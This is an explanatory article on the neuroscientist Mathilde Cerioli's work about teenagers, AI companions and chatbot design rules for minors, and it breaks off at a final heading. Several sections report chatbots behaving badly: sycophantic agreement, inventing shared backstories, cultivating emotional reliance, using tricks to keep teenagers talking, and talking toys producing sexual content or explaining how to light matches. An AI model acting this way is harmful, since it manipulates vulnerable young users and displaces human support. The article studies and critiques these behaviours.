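# Mathilde Cerioli on children, development and the risks of AI companions

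## From neuropsychology to AI for children, up to early 2025

Mathilde Cerioli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects the development of children and adolescents. She is chief scientist of everyone.AI, a nonprofit devoted to that subject, and a member of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Her central argument is that talking to chatbots as they would to a friend can displace social experience that teenagers need at that age. She thinks the remedy is mainly to change how the chatbots behave.

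Cerioli came to the subject from clinical work with children as a neuropsychologist, a specialist in how the brain shapes thinking and behavior. She holds a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, according to the biography in Seton Hall Law's *Mathilde Cerioli*. Her doctoral thesis looked at whether video games and board games could improve children's cognitive functioning. She described this path in a podcast interview, Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026). The podcast's notes list her university as the Université de Montréal. She publishes research under the name Mathilde Neugnot-Cerioli.

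She told the podcast that an older interest in how surroundings shape a child drew her to AI. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, changed both the tools children use and the behavior of the people around them. She is co-founder and chief scientist of everyone.AI, according to the OECD's speaker page *Mathilde Cerioli* and the moderator who introduced her at a June 2026 panel, recorded in OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026).

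### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Developers build some apps for companionship and tune the underlying model to form a relationship with the user. ChatGPT and Gemini are general chatbots, made to answer questions and help with tasks, but a lonely fifteen-year-old can still use one as a confidant. Cerioli described to Pixel Parenting how this tends to happen. A teenager gets good help with homework, then asks about a quarrel with a friend, gets an answer that also feels good, and comes back with something more personal. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how a particular teenager uses it, and Cerioli herself doubts that "AI companion" has any clear definition.

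A general chatbot can end up in this role partly because of how it is trained. The model learns from human writing, much of it about people relating to one another. Human raters then compare possible answers and mark the better one, and Cerioli thinks they usually favor the answer that feels more social. She doesn't think the developers planned this.

Three more terms recur in her work. The first, anthropomorphism, means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something nonhuman. People do it to pets and cars. Children do it more than adults, which is partly why they can love a stuffed animal so much. Unlike a car, a chatbot answers, and it may say that it *wanted* to bring something up or that it has an idea, which reinforces the impression that it is someone.

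A parasocial interaction is an exchange that feels social to one side although the other side cannot reciprocate. Cerioli gives the example of a teenager who reports a bad day with a friend. One chatbot replies that the situation sounds difficult and offers two things to try. Another makes the same two suggestions but opens like a girlfriend who has been through it all herself. The second reply has more of what Cerioli calls parasocial pull, because it signals what sort of relationship is on offer.

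Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or approval so regularly that it takes the place of people. A child who asks for three ways to handle an awkward situation and then tries one is not relying on the chatbot in this sense, and Cerioli thinks this use can help the child grow. She worries about the teenager who asks the chatbot what to wear each morning and checks every text message with it before replying to a friend. She thinks even good advice can have a downside if the child stops asking a parent, because a parent who gives worse advice at least learns what is going on in the child's life.

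### The forecast of May 2024

Most of these ideas already appear, in less developed form, in everyone.AI's first research report, *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*, published in May 2024, eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty (2024) tried to anticipate what AI would mean for people from birth to about 25, when, by their account, the brain finishes developing. Because there was little research on children and generative AI, they interviewed specialists and reviewed what was known about child development and children's use of older technology.

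The interviews are the weaker half of the method. The number of experts is 15 in the abstract, 16 in the method section and 14 in the appendix's list of names. Nine of those 14 come from AI and technology and only five from child development, and those five include a product design leader at the online-course company Udemy. One of the nine, Gregory Renard, is president of everyone.AI's own board. The interviews averaged 105.4 minutes and totalled 14 hours and 3 minutes, which implies only eight interviews. The two authors concede that the group was small and not randomly chosen, and that their reading was not a systematic review, so their conclusions are informed hypotheses.

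The reasoning starts from sensitive periods, stretches of development when the brain learns a particular skill easily. Learning the same skill later is harder. For instance, children who left deprived orphanages for better surroundings before the age of two later had higher IQ scores than children who did not. If timing matters that much, the effect of an hour with a device depends on what the child would otherwise have been doing, and whether the child was due to learn it at that age. Researchers call this displacement, and Cerioli has based her arguments on it since the 2024 report.

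The authors expected little benefit for children under three. Babies and toddlers learn poorly from screens and need an adult who responds to what they do, so an AI product could easily displace the conversation they learn language from. As evidence, the authors cite a 2010 cohort study by Pagani and colleagues, in which each extra hour of television at age two was associated with 7% less classroom engagement and 6% lower mathematics proficiency in fourth grade. The study examined television, not AI, and the association does not establish that television caused these differences.

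The outlook is better for children from three to about six. They ask questions constantly but usually can't read or write, so a talking assistant is the first digital source they can consult on their own. In experiments, conversational characters in children's television had already improved learning. The limits come from the child's understanding. Children under five tend to ask a voice assistant questions it has no way to answer, such as where their belongings are, and preschoolers will copy even the pointless actions of a humanoid robot, much as they copy people.

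After age five, the problem becomes too much trust. Children, like adults, tend to prefer a machine's information to a person's, and may keep trusting the machine after it has been wrong. The authors feared that children would start bringing it their personal problems without realizing that it had only some of the facts.

They saw promise in AI at school for tutoring in isolated communities, immediate feedback, and better support for pupils with disabilities. They also thought a game AI that adjusts to the player's skill could teach well, provided it gives scaffolding, meaning help that leads a learner to work something out instead of supplying the answer. The report is more positive about video games than parents might expect, which may reflect Cerioli's thesis on games. They were much less positive about points and badges. Hanus and Fox had found in 2015 that students in a gamified course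 lost motivation over time and scored lower in the final exam than a class without the game elements.

The authors warned separately about adolescents. Between roughly 12 and 20, the brain's reward system matures ahead of the regions that handle planning and restraint, so they expected products designed to hold attention to work especially well at that age. They were concerned about lost sleep, poorer concentration and less patience for delayed rewards.

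Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty discussed chatbots and friendship only briefly in the report. They thought that conversational AI might ease loneliness, and noted that social robots had helped some autistic children with social skills, though they knew of no randomized controlled study with neurotypical children. As warning signs, they cited some users of companion chatbots who had put the AI's supposed needs ahead of their own, and children who had formed close bonds even with the clumsy voice assistants of the time. They suggested that a child whose robot breaks or whose service shuts down might grieve as for a pet. They called for close monitoring, and perhaps for limits on what AI companions can do with children. Nearly all the evidence for this passage came from adults, or from devices that could not keep up a long conversation.

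They recommended that governments adapt the risk categories of the EU's AI Act to children, since a product that is harmless to adults may not be harmless to a six-year-old. Committees from several disciplines should decide which uses of conversational AI suit which ages. The age threshold in rules on collecting minors' data should rise from 13 to 15, and digital products for children should be tested as strictly as physical toys. Companies should turn on parental controls by default, avoid addictive features, and run randomized trials before they advertise a benefit. Parents and teachers should get training in what AI can and can't do, along with age ratings like those for films. They also wanted an international expert body modeled on the UN's climate panel.

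Hardly any of this concerns how a chatbot should talk. The proposals cover who may use a product, what content it may show and how long it should hold a child's attention, but not whether it may call itself a friend. Cerioli's detailed work on that appeared from autumn 2025 onward.

### How the forecast has held up

At the June 2026 panel, Cerioli said that the first surveys of young people, two years earlier, had included questions about cheating on homework, because that was what worried parents and teachers, but none about companionship. Now, she said, at least one in two teenagers used AI for companionship once in a while. She gave no source for the figure on stage, but in an interview with Pixel Parenting the same month she cited surveys by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that follows how young people use technology, as the source for the trend. The figure includes occasional use, which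 is far from emotional reliance.

She told the OpenAI audience that the shift had been foreseeable. She recalled that in her early conversations with experts, emotional reliance among teenagers kept coming up as "the next big thing in mental health". The experts had no good data on children and AI, but they understood adolescents, attachment and parasocial relationships.

The 2024 report partly supports her. It raises concerns that children will take personal problems to a machine and become attached to it, and many teenagers now do both. But it does not single out teenagers as the group most likely to become attached, or companionship as the risk to watch. It gives far more space to screen time, video games and virtual reality, the last of which did not come up at the 2026 panel.

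The expectation about education is easier to check, at least for usage. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said on the same panel that about 90% of OpenAI's users aged 13 to 18 use the company's products for learning in a given week. That is the company's own figure, and it does not measure whether they learn more, which was the condition for the 2024 report's optimism. Talking toys are also on sale. Cerioli says they are not yet widely used, and she advises extreme caution.

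### everyone.AI and the coalition

The report gave everyone.AI material to present to governments and companies. On its page on the donation platform Benevity, *everyone.AI INC*, the organization says it advises regulators on rules for AI that involves children, helps companies adapt their products, trains parents and educators, and runs conferences. Its work covers ages 0 to 25, as the report does. Anne-Sophie Seret is its executive director. Neither the Benevity page nor the group's project description in the Paris Peace Forum's *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025) names any funders. This omission matters because the organization advises the companies whose products it studies. The 2024 report thanks the French consulate in San Francisco for its support, but describes that support as insight and guidance.

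The connection to France helped Cerioli's team. Clara Chappaz, who became France's minister for AI in September 2024, recalled at the OpenAI panel that she first met the team in San Francisco soon after her appointment and wondered who these people were, all of them French and rather alone in pressing the issue. A few months later, France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies, which gave the team a platform.

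There, on 10 February 2025, the Paris Peace Forum (2025), a France-based platform for international cooperation, announced a global coalition on children and AI that it would lead with everyone.AI. Nine governments took part: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. The AI companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face joined, as did the media group Vivendi and two smaller firms. Common Sense Media and the British children's charities 5Rights and NSPCC were among the 18 civil society members, and UNICEF and UNESCO were closely associated with the work. Cerioli and Renard were listed as experts, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online.

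The coalition began as the Beneficial AI for Children Coalition and later took the name iRAISE. Its founding call to action, which appears in the Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*, warns that generative AI's capacity to mimic human relationships can foster manipulative parasocial interactions and unhealthy attachments. This concern had taken up a few paragraphs in 2024 and was now prominent. The text commits members to seven principles, including child safety, privacy and age-appropriate design, and to developing shared guidelines for judging AI products that children use. It sets no deadlines or penalties. The companies that make those products help write the guidelines, which gives the coalition access to the companies and lets them influence the standard.

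Membership has grown since the launch, to 11 governments according to the biography at Seton Hall Law. A copy of the iRAISE home page lists 12, adding Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Uruguay to the original nine, and includes Microsoft among the companies. The copy is weaker evidence because it is hosted on an unrelated site.

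## The argument about teenagers and companion chatbots, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 Cerioli had narrowed her subject from childhood as a whole to teenagers between 13 and 18, and to chatbots that talk to them like people. The company teams she consulted had named this age group as the most urgent, since 13 is often the legal age for using a chatbot without supervision. Writing as Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), she published her full argument that March in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, after six months of consultations with researchers, companies and young people. The argument moves step by step from the adolescent brain to the incentives of AI companies, and its early steps have much better support than the later ones.

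### Why friction matters

The argument starts from the mismatch described in the 2024 report, between a reward system that matures early and restraint that matures more slowly. Cerioli argues that this is why teenagers can reason well when calm and still take risks when friends are watching or a reward is close. In the same years they turn from their parents toward their peers, whose approval or rejection starts to matter a great deal. Brain-imaging and behavioral studies going back to the early 2000s support this part of the argument well.

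Peers also give blunt feedback. Suppose a fifteen-year-old teases a friend, expecting a laugh, and hears that the friend hates it. Psychologists call this gap between expectation and outcome a prediction error. It is uncomfortable and prompts the teenager to revise an assumption about the friend and behave differently next time. Cerioli uses the term "social friction" for the disagreement, embarrassment, rejection and repair in real relationships. She told Pixel Parenting that this friction is "not a bug" but "a feature of development".

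Research supports the general idea that people learn from outcomes that surprise them, and the weight they give to feedback changes during adolescence. It is less clear how much friction teenagers need, or what kind. Rejection may teach a teenager tact or only hurt them. Cerioli writes only that exposure to friction "can be developmentally functional", and she bases this on the agreement of the experts she consulted as well as on published work. A researcher writing in Scientific American likewise describes friends as relationship practice, because a child has to allow for a friend who is tired, crabby or easily frustrated. But the researcher puts at least as much weight on a loyal friend's support during bullying, a benefit that has little to do with friction.

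### What an agreeable chatbot takes away

A chatbot is available at any hour, answers at once and often takes the user's side. In the podcast, Cerioli says that a teenager who asks why a friend might have acted a certain way will probably get several explanations. If the same teenager complains that the friend always does this and isn't a great friend, the chatbot may simply agree. Her report cites research on this tendency, which AI researchers call sycophancy, so there is little doubt that it exists.

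The claim that agreeable design deprives teenagers of something they need to learn is an inference. When Cerioli writes that such design can reduce a teenager's exposure to correction, she cites a 2022 review of social learning in adolescence, not a study of chatbot users. The inference also holds only if the chatbot replaces conversations with people or makes the teenager less willing to have them. An agreeable conversation at eleven at night does not by itself reduce the disagreement a teenager encounters at school.

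In the podcast she describes two further losses. A chatbot never brings up a problem of its own, so the teenager never gets to help, and she thinks being trusted with someone's problem can feel even better than receiving support. A teenager who takes every difficulty to a chatbot may never find out whether they could have managed alone, like a child who never takes the training wheels off a bicycle. Both points are plausible, but she offers them as a clinician's reasoning and cites no study.

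The last step in Cerioli's argument concerns commercial incentives. Social media companies treat likes, shares and watch time as signs that people value a product, and they tune the product to get more of them. If AI companies do the same, they have an incentive to make chatbots warm and agreeable, because those traits bring teenagers back. Cerioli presents this as a possibility, by analogy with recommendation systems, and has no internal company data to test it. Training on human ratings could also make chatbots warm and agreeable, even without a commercial motive.

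### Younger children and talking toys

For younger children, Cerioli worries about a different skill, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling. Children are learning it between about four and eight, the age at which she expects them to use talking toys. She told Pixel Parenting that a child can't practice this on something that has no mind. The toys she was discussing don't take turns properly, and a child who dislikes an answer can shake the toy or change the subject, which doesn't work on a friend. She also complained that safety rules cover choking hazards but not what toys say, and cited a report on toys that had explained how to light a match or produced sexual content.

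Children have always talked to dolls, which have no minds either, so the objection must be to the toy's answers. A Swedish experiment bears on whether children would take such answers seriously. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University let children aged six and eight choose, for each of 21 questions, whether to ask a parent by phone or ChatGPT's voice mode. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), the children chose ChatGPT more often when the question was about another person's glance, silence or motive. These laboratory choices don't show that the children became worse at reading people, and Cerioli herself thinks talking toys could be useful once somebody has done the necessary work.

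### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

The table separates three easily confused survey measures: whether teenagers have ever used a chatbot, whether they use one regularly, and whether they use it for company or comfort. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the Common Sense Media survey, and the Pew Research Center figures come from Cerioli's report. The British numbers are from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), with details from Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 teenagers in three countries, all of whom had already used a chatbot.

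| Survey | Has used | Uses regularly | Uses for company or emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 (US, ages 13 to 17) | 72% (AI companions) | 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily | About a third, for any social purpose |
| Pew, 2025 (US teenagers) | About two-thirds (any chatbot) | About three in ten daily | No figure |
| Ofcom, November 2026 (UK, ages 11 to 17) | 81% in the past six months | 35% of child users daily | 9% of users aged 8 to 17 |
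| Bickham and colleagues, late 2025 (ages 13 to 17) | All, by design | Daily: US 36%, Brazil 46%, France about 20% | Frequently socialize with it: US 30%, Brazil 34%, France 13% |

The Common Sense Media survey doesn't support Cerioli's statement that half of teenagers use AI for companionship or emotional support. It found that half use AI companions regularly for any reason, and that a third use them for social purposes, including role-play and conversation practice. Cerioli distinguishes between the two figures in her written report.

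The British figures are lower still. In an earlier Ofcom survey, which DIGIT covered in May 2026, 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. Ofcom includes eight-year-olds and asks a narrower question, which probably explains part of the gap. Some teenagers may also keep quiet about using AI this way. When Cerioli asked a youth group whether they discussed it with one another, they said they would never admit to it, for fear of being judged.

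Even so, companionship is a minority use in all of these surveys. Bickham and colleagues also found that more than half of the teenagers in each country had asked parents or peers for advice on the same topics they took to a chatbot, which counts against the idea that chatbots are wholly replacing people. However, a third of the American teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had at some point chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

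### Whether friendlier language creates attachment

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested chatbots' conversational style on the relevant age group. They showed 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two transcripts in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot says it cares, is proud of the student and will always be there. In the other, it is kind but points out that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. The transcripts were almost equal in length and shown in random order.

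Of the adolescents who stated a preference, 66.8% chose the friendlier chatbot, compared with 53.4% of parents. Only 13.8% of adolescents chose the plainer one, about half the share among parents. On a five-point scale, adolescents rated the friendlier chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 vs. 2.83) and for seeming human (4.03 vs. 3.30). They also trusted it somewhat more. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, which matters to Cerioli's case because it suggests that a chatbot can be useful without declaring friendship.

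The adolescents only read someone else's conversation, in a survey that took about 15 minutes, so the experiment measures first impressions, not attachment. The transcripts also differ in more than warmth. The student's lines vary, and the plainer chatbot talks stiffly about itself in the third person, which could put off a reader of any age. Cerioli lists the study among findings that "independently support" her premises. It is not wholly independent of her report, though, because its lead author, Pilyoung Kim, contributed to the report and spoke at the workshop behind it.

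The best evidence on what happens after weeks of real conversation comes from adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same model. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions ranged in manner, in steps, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

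The warmer versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, participants felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 10 points better understood, and moved about 14 points toward seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. But the pleasure wore off. People initially rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more ends up wanting the AI more while liking it less. This supports Cerioli's suspicion about training on quick human ratings, because raters judge a reply when warmth is most appealing. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, however, close to that of the typical model released in 2025.

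However, the same trial found no discernible effect of warmth on emotional health, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a small average effect over a month. The trial therefore supports Cerioli's argument about attachment but not, in adults over four weeks, her argument about damaged social lives. Participants who talked about emotional matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A comparison with a separate group, who had only one conversation, suggests that this gap arose because discussing politics improved emotional health, not because discussing emotional matters harmed it.

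Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with people. People often cite the trial for this finding, but it did not randomize how long participants talked; they chose that themselves. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month.

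With time spent held constant, however, both groups assigned to voice ended less lonely and less dependent than the group assigned to text, though the differences were tiny (0.03 or 0.04 on a four-point loneliness scale) and faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Voice also led people to talk longer, which complicates the comparison. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT made the participants as a whole more or less lonely.

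Fang and colleagues concluded that a more humanlike design does not necessarily worsen outcomes. Cerioli's report cites their correlation with time spent but omits this conclusion. The conclusion poses a difficulty for her emphasis on anthropomorphism, though perhaps not a severe one. Voice is only one way a chatbot can seem human, and Kirk and colleagues varied what the model said, which is closer to what she wants companies to change.

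### Lonely teenagers

Heavy users of chatbots may have been lonely before they started using them. The adolescents in Kim's experiment who preferred the friendlier chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. They had only just read transcripts of the two chatbots, so the chatbots can't have caused these differences. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as social compensation, in which people who lack support offline look for it in technology.

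Researchers have met the same problem with earlier technology. Fang and colleagues cite work describing loneliness as both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. They also cite a study in which intensely involved video gamers fared better than lonely people who played casually, although the intense players looked more like problem cases. A long chatbot session is therefore weak evidence of harm on its own. Cerioli partly accepts this. She advises parents to ask what a teenager gets from the chatbot before worrying about the hours spent on it, because the answer may reveal that the teenager has lost a friend or is having trouble with classmates.

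Some teenagers describe harm in their own words. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports a 2026 analysis of 318 Reddit posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers found all six recognized components of behavioral addiction in the posts, including withdrawal, relapse and a need for increasing use. Some posters had lost sleep or fallen behind at school. About a quarter described using Character.AI, a companion app, for emotional or psychological support. But the researchers had picked posts about dependency on the app, so the sample can show what dependency looks like but not how common it is. It also can't establish that the app caused the problems the posters blamed on it.

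A young user once told Cerioli after a talk that she had spent 20 hours of a weekend with an AI companion, then got frightened and stopped. She said she grieved for it afterwards and was too ashamed to tell anyone.

Other teenagers report benefits, sometimes alongside the same worries. In the Reddit discussions studied in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), teenagers used companions to confide, explore who they are and rehearse relationships. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares parents' and teenagers' forums, adds a classification of benefits because most existing classifications list only risks. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) treats regular use of an AI for comfort as a problem only when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy.

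Teenagers tell Cerioli they like that a chatbot doesn't judge them or worry about them as a parent would. She writes that supportive tools are a particular opportunity for teenagers who are anxious, isolated or without an adult they trust, but she also considers these teenagers the most at risk. Her concern about displacement applies if the chatbot becomes a shy fifteen-year-old's reason not to have a conversation, but not if it helps them prepare for the conversation and then have it. A one-time survey can't show which of these is happening.

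### Chatbots that build a skill

Cerioli favors chatbots that have a limited purpose and leave the effort to the teenager. Her main evidence is a 2024 field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues on high school students learning mathematics. Students with access to a GPT-4 tutor did better on practice problems. When the researchers took the tutor away, students who had used a version resembling ordinary ChatGPT did worse than those who had never had one. A second version, which gave hints and had guardrails, reduced that loss.

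In interviews she puts this as a question for teenagers: are they running with AI, or is AI running for them? A friend who joins you on a training run makes it easier to go, but you don't get fitter if the friend runs the five kilometers for you.

The experiment is good evidence that design matters, since the students used the same underlying model. However, Cerioli reports only that the hints limited a harm, not that they left students better at mathematics than those with no tutor. Randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had mixed results, with clear gains in Sierra Leone, small gains in Tennessee similar to those of students without the tutor, and lower grades at an American university. Findings about mathematics are also weaker evidence about friendship. A mathematics test taken without the tutor can show what a student has learned, but there is no equally simple test of whether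 a teenager has learned to make up after a quarrel.

### Acting before the long-term results

No long-term study has followed teenagers who use these chatbots. *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), from the British online safety group Internet Matters, called the lasting effects on children's development unknown, and Cerioli's report the following year found mostly surveys and short studies. She concedes that findings in adults don't necessarily apply to adolescents, and that her workshops collected expert judgment and did not establish cause.

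Cerioli replies that waiting for more research is also a decision. Teenagers have taken up chatbots faster than researchers can study their use, and companies change their models so often that a result can be out of date within months. She argues that related research on adolescent learning, anthropomorphism and adults' attachment to chatbots is already enough to identify likely risks and act on them. She told Pixel Parenting that social media had been an experiment on an entire generation, and that bringing in experts earlier might have made it better.

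Models change so fast that expert judgment about one can go out of date as quickly as a study of it. Cerioli's case for acting early is most convincing where teenagers would lose little. A chatbot would be just as useful, for example, if it stopped telling returning children that it missed them. The case for barring teenagers from chatbots would be much weaker, and she doesn't propose it. Her report concludes that teenagers should have access to generative AI and benefit from it.

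## Design rules for chatbots used by teenagers, from autumn 2025

In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Cerioli recounts that her team began by asking product and safety staff at AI companies what they found hardest about young users, and that the same questions kept coming up. Staff wanted to know how human a chatbot's persona should be, how often it should remind a teenager that it isn't a person, and whether a conversation should stop after a certain time or number of turns. They also asked when a chatbot should refuse or deflect a request, when it should offer scaffolding instead of an answer, and what it should do if a teenager mentions suicide.

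The companies tended to treat these as separate features or rare emergencies. Cerioli came to think that most of them concerned the point at which support becomes undue influence over a teenager's feelings. On that view, time limits and reminders address only a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the chatbot behaves like a friend.

Cerioli then took the questions to outside experts. The report's appendix names 17, most of them researchers in child development, education or media. The experts wanted to define wellbeing as a set of capacities, such as tolerating frustration and forming independent judgments, and not only as the absence of a clinical problem. That definition fits her argument about social friction, but it makes any rule harder to test.

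### The iRAISE Lab

In autumn 2025 the coalition held a two-day workshop, the iRAISE Lab, to turn these concerns into something companies could check. Product, safety, trust and design staff worked with children's charities and academic researchers. The report doesn't name the companies or give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry supports the results.

The Lab began with talks. Sonia Tiwari, a children's media researcher, explained how children can understand that an AI isn't human and still respond to it socially. Sonia Livingstone spoke about the rights at stake when an AI passes as human. Polina Lulu, of the group Youth Voices, spoke about young people's own views. Small groups then worked through realistic situations: a quarrel with a friend, a homework problem and an everyday request for advice. They read a short message from an imaginary teenager,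 drafted several replies and compared them. In the final session, the participants identified where they agreed, separating behavior they would rule out immediately from behavior they needed more evidence to judge.

The participants wrote the replies themselves, as hypothetical chatbots with varying degrees of restraint. Cerioli acknowledges that their friendliest replies may not match those of products on the market. The exercise therefore shows how specialists react to a style of reply, but not how often teenagers encounter it.

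### Cues and their intensity

The groups needed a shared vocabulary to compare replies. Before the Lab, the team had drafted one with three categories of cues. Anthropomorphic cues suggested an inner life, relational cues presented the chatbot as one of the teenager's friends, and "feedback dynamics" covered how it handled disagreement and approval. The feedback category turned out to be too broad, because a reply can be kind without agreeing, or agree without flattering, and a reviewer can't reliably cover all of that with a single rating.

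After the Lab, the team settled on three families:

- Anthropomorphic cues make the chatbot seem like a person, for example when it writes "I'm sad" or claims a physical sensation.
- Interactional cues concern how it conducts the conversation, for example whether it makes jokes or copies the teenager's way of talking.
- Relational cues define a relationship, for example when it calls itself a friend or promises loyalty.

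The team places each cue on a scale from low to high intensity. Cerioli wants some empathy allowed, but not an unlimited amount, and a yes-or-no test could not set such a limit. At OpenAI's June 2026 panel, she said that a chatbot should show some empathy and, in some situations, some initiative. For example, a tutoring chatbot should ask a child which part of the lesson was confusing. She was less sure that a chatbot should take the same initiative with a child in distress.

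The right level of a cue therefore depends on the situation, which the chatbot often doesn't know. Teenagers write to it in private and may explain very little. This is a serious problem for any fixed standard. Cerioli's answer for now is to make the chatbot more reserved when it knows little about the situation.

A systematic review, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), gives some support to the gradient. In all five types of outcome it covers, the same humanlike behavior brought both developmental benefits and harms, so a behavior cannot simply be labeled good or bad. But the review also describes the beneficial features as inseparable from the risky ones. If that is right, reducing a humanlike cue will usually also remove some benefit to children, and experts who set a threshold are trading benefits against risks.

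Another problem is the gradient's assumption that risk rises with intensity. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults became most attached to a moderately warm model, not the warmest. If teenagers respond the same way, a threshold that catches only the warmest replies would miss those most likely to create attachment.

The cues that make a chatbot seem human seem to be measurable. Cerioli cites a 2025 study in which Google DeepMind researchers tracked anthropomorphic behavior over several turns of conversation. Their measurements matched people's judgments of how human a model seemed.

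### The jealous best friend

One exercise from the Lab shows how the cues work. A teenager writes that they fought with their best friend, who gets jealous when they talk to other friends. The groups wrote a restrained reply and a more intense one, and tried to keep the practical advice the same in both.

| Part of the reply | Restrained version | Intense version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | None | Says it is really sorry and that this hurts |
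| Backstory | None | Claims to have gone through jealousy in friendships at the same age |
| Relationship | None | Tells the teenager "I'm here with you" |
| What to tell the friend | Wait until both are calm; say that the friendship matters but the jealousy feels like pressure; ask what would help | The same, with identical suggested wording |
| If it keeps happening | Set a clear boundary | The same |
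| Next step | Talk to a trusted adult if stuck | Tell the chatbot what the friend said, and plan the next message together |

The expression of sympathy is the mildest of these cues, and plenty of adults would want a chatbot to say something like it. The backstory is worse because the chatbot was never the teenager's age and is inventing a shared experience. "I'm here with you" presents the chatbot as a companion in the quarrel. The last row probably matters most. In the restrained reply, the chatbot directs the teenager to an adult if they get stuck, while in the intense one it asks them to come back for help writing the next text to the friend.

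The groups consistently judged the intense version riskier, even though its advice was sound. Cerioli describes the exercise as a controlled test in which the advice stays the same, and she writes that both versions point to trusted support if needed. But the intense reply never mentions an adult, so the two replies differ in advice as well as tone, and participants may have been reacting partly to that omission. A cleaner comparison would have kept the sentence about an adult in both replies.

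Her broader point, which doesn't depend on this detail, is that a safety filter for harmful content would flag neither reply, even though one gives the teenager more reason to return to the chatbot than to go to a person.

The example is also a single exchange. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), which tested chatbots on mental health, found that they often answered brief, clear prompts appropriately but did much worse in longer conversations like the ones teenagers have. One warm reply about a jealous friend might do no harm, but a rating of that reply can't show the effect of a month of similar replies.

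### Seven rules for users under 18

The participants agreed on seven rules that they considered non-negotiable for anyone under 18. They thought that breaking these could do serious harm, and that whatever benefit a teenager might lose was small or available elsewhere. In plain words, with reasons drawn mainly from Cerioli's report, the rules are:

- A chatbot should not be sexual or romantic with a teenager, even in role-play. Simulated intimacy can resemble real care, and vulnerable teenagers may lose track of the difference.
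- It should not encourage emotional reliance or suggest that only it understands the teenager. This can draw them away from people who could help, and a company may profit from the attachment.
- It should be clear that it is not human, and should not hint that it has feelings or can have a human relationship. Many teenagers know they are talking to software and still feel that it is someone.
- It should not agree with everything by default. Constant approval takes the place of the honest reactions teenagers would get from other people.
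- It should be cautious when it knows little about the situation. A one-line complaint about a friend leaves out the friend's side, and sound advice may depend on it.
- It should have a set way of responding to self-harm and similar disclosures, one that leads to human help and not to more conversation with the chatbot. Cerioli cites a study that put teenage health crises to consumer chatbots and found their safeguards inconsistent.
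- It should not use tricks to keep a teenager talking or to make leaving harder. Stopping is hard enough already. In Drexel University's account of teenagers who worried about their attachment to chatbots, the researcher Namvarpour says that stepping away "can feel like distancing from something meaningful".

Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can recognize romantic role-play in a transcript. Excessive agreement only shows over many replies, and the rule doesn't specify how much is too much. "Cautious" is vaguer still, since one company could take it to mean asking a question first and another, refusing to answer.

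The seven rules also leave out memory and personalization, which the experts had named, along with persona and reminders, among the features that mattered. Memory allows a chatbot to ask the next day how the talk with the jealous friend went. The omission may reflect a lack of time or evidence. But companies helped draw up the list, and a list that everyone must accept tends to exclude what any major participant opposes. The report doesn't record who objected to what.

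### What the participants left open

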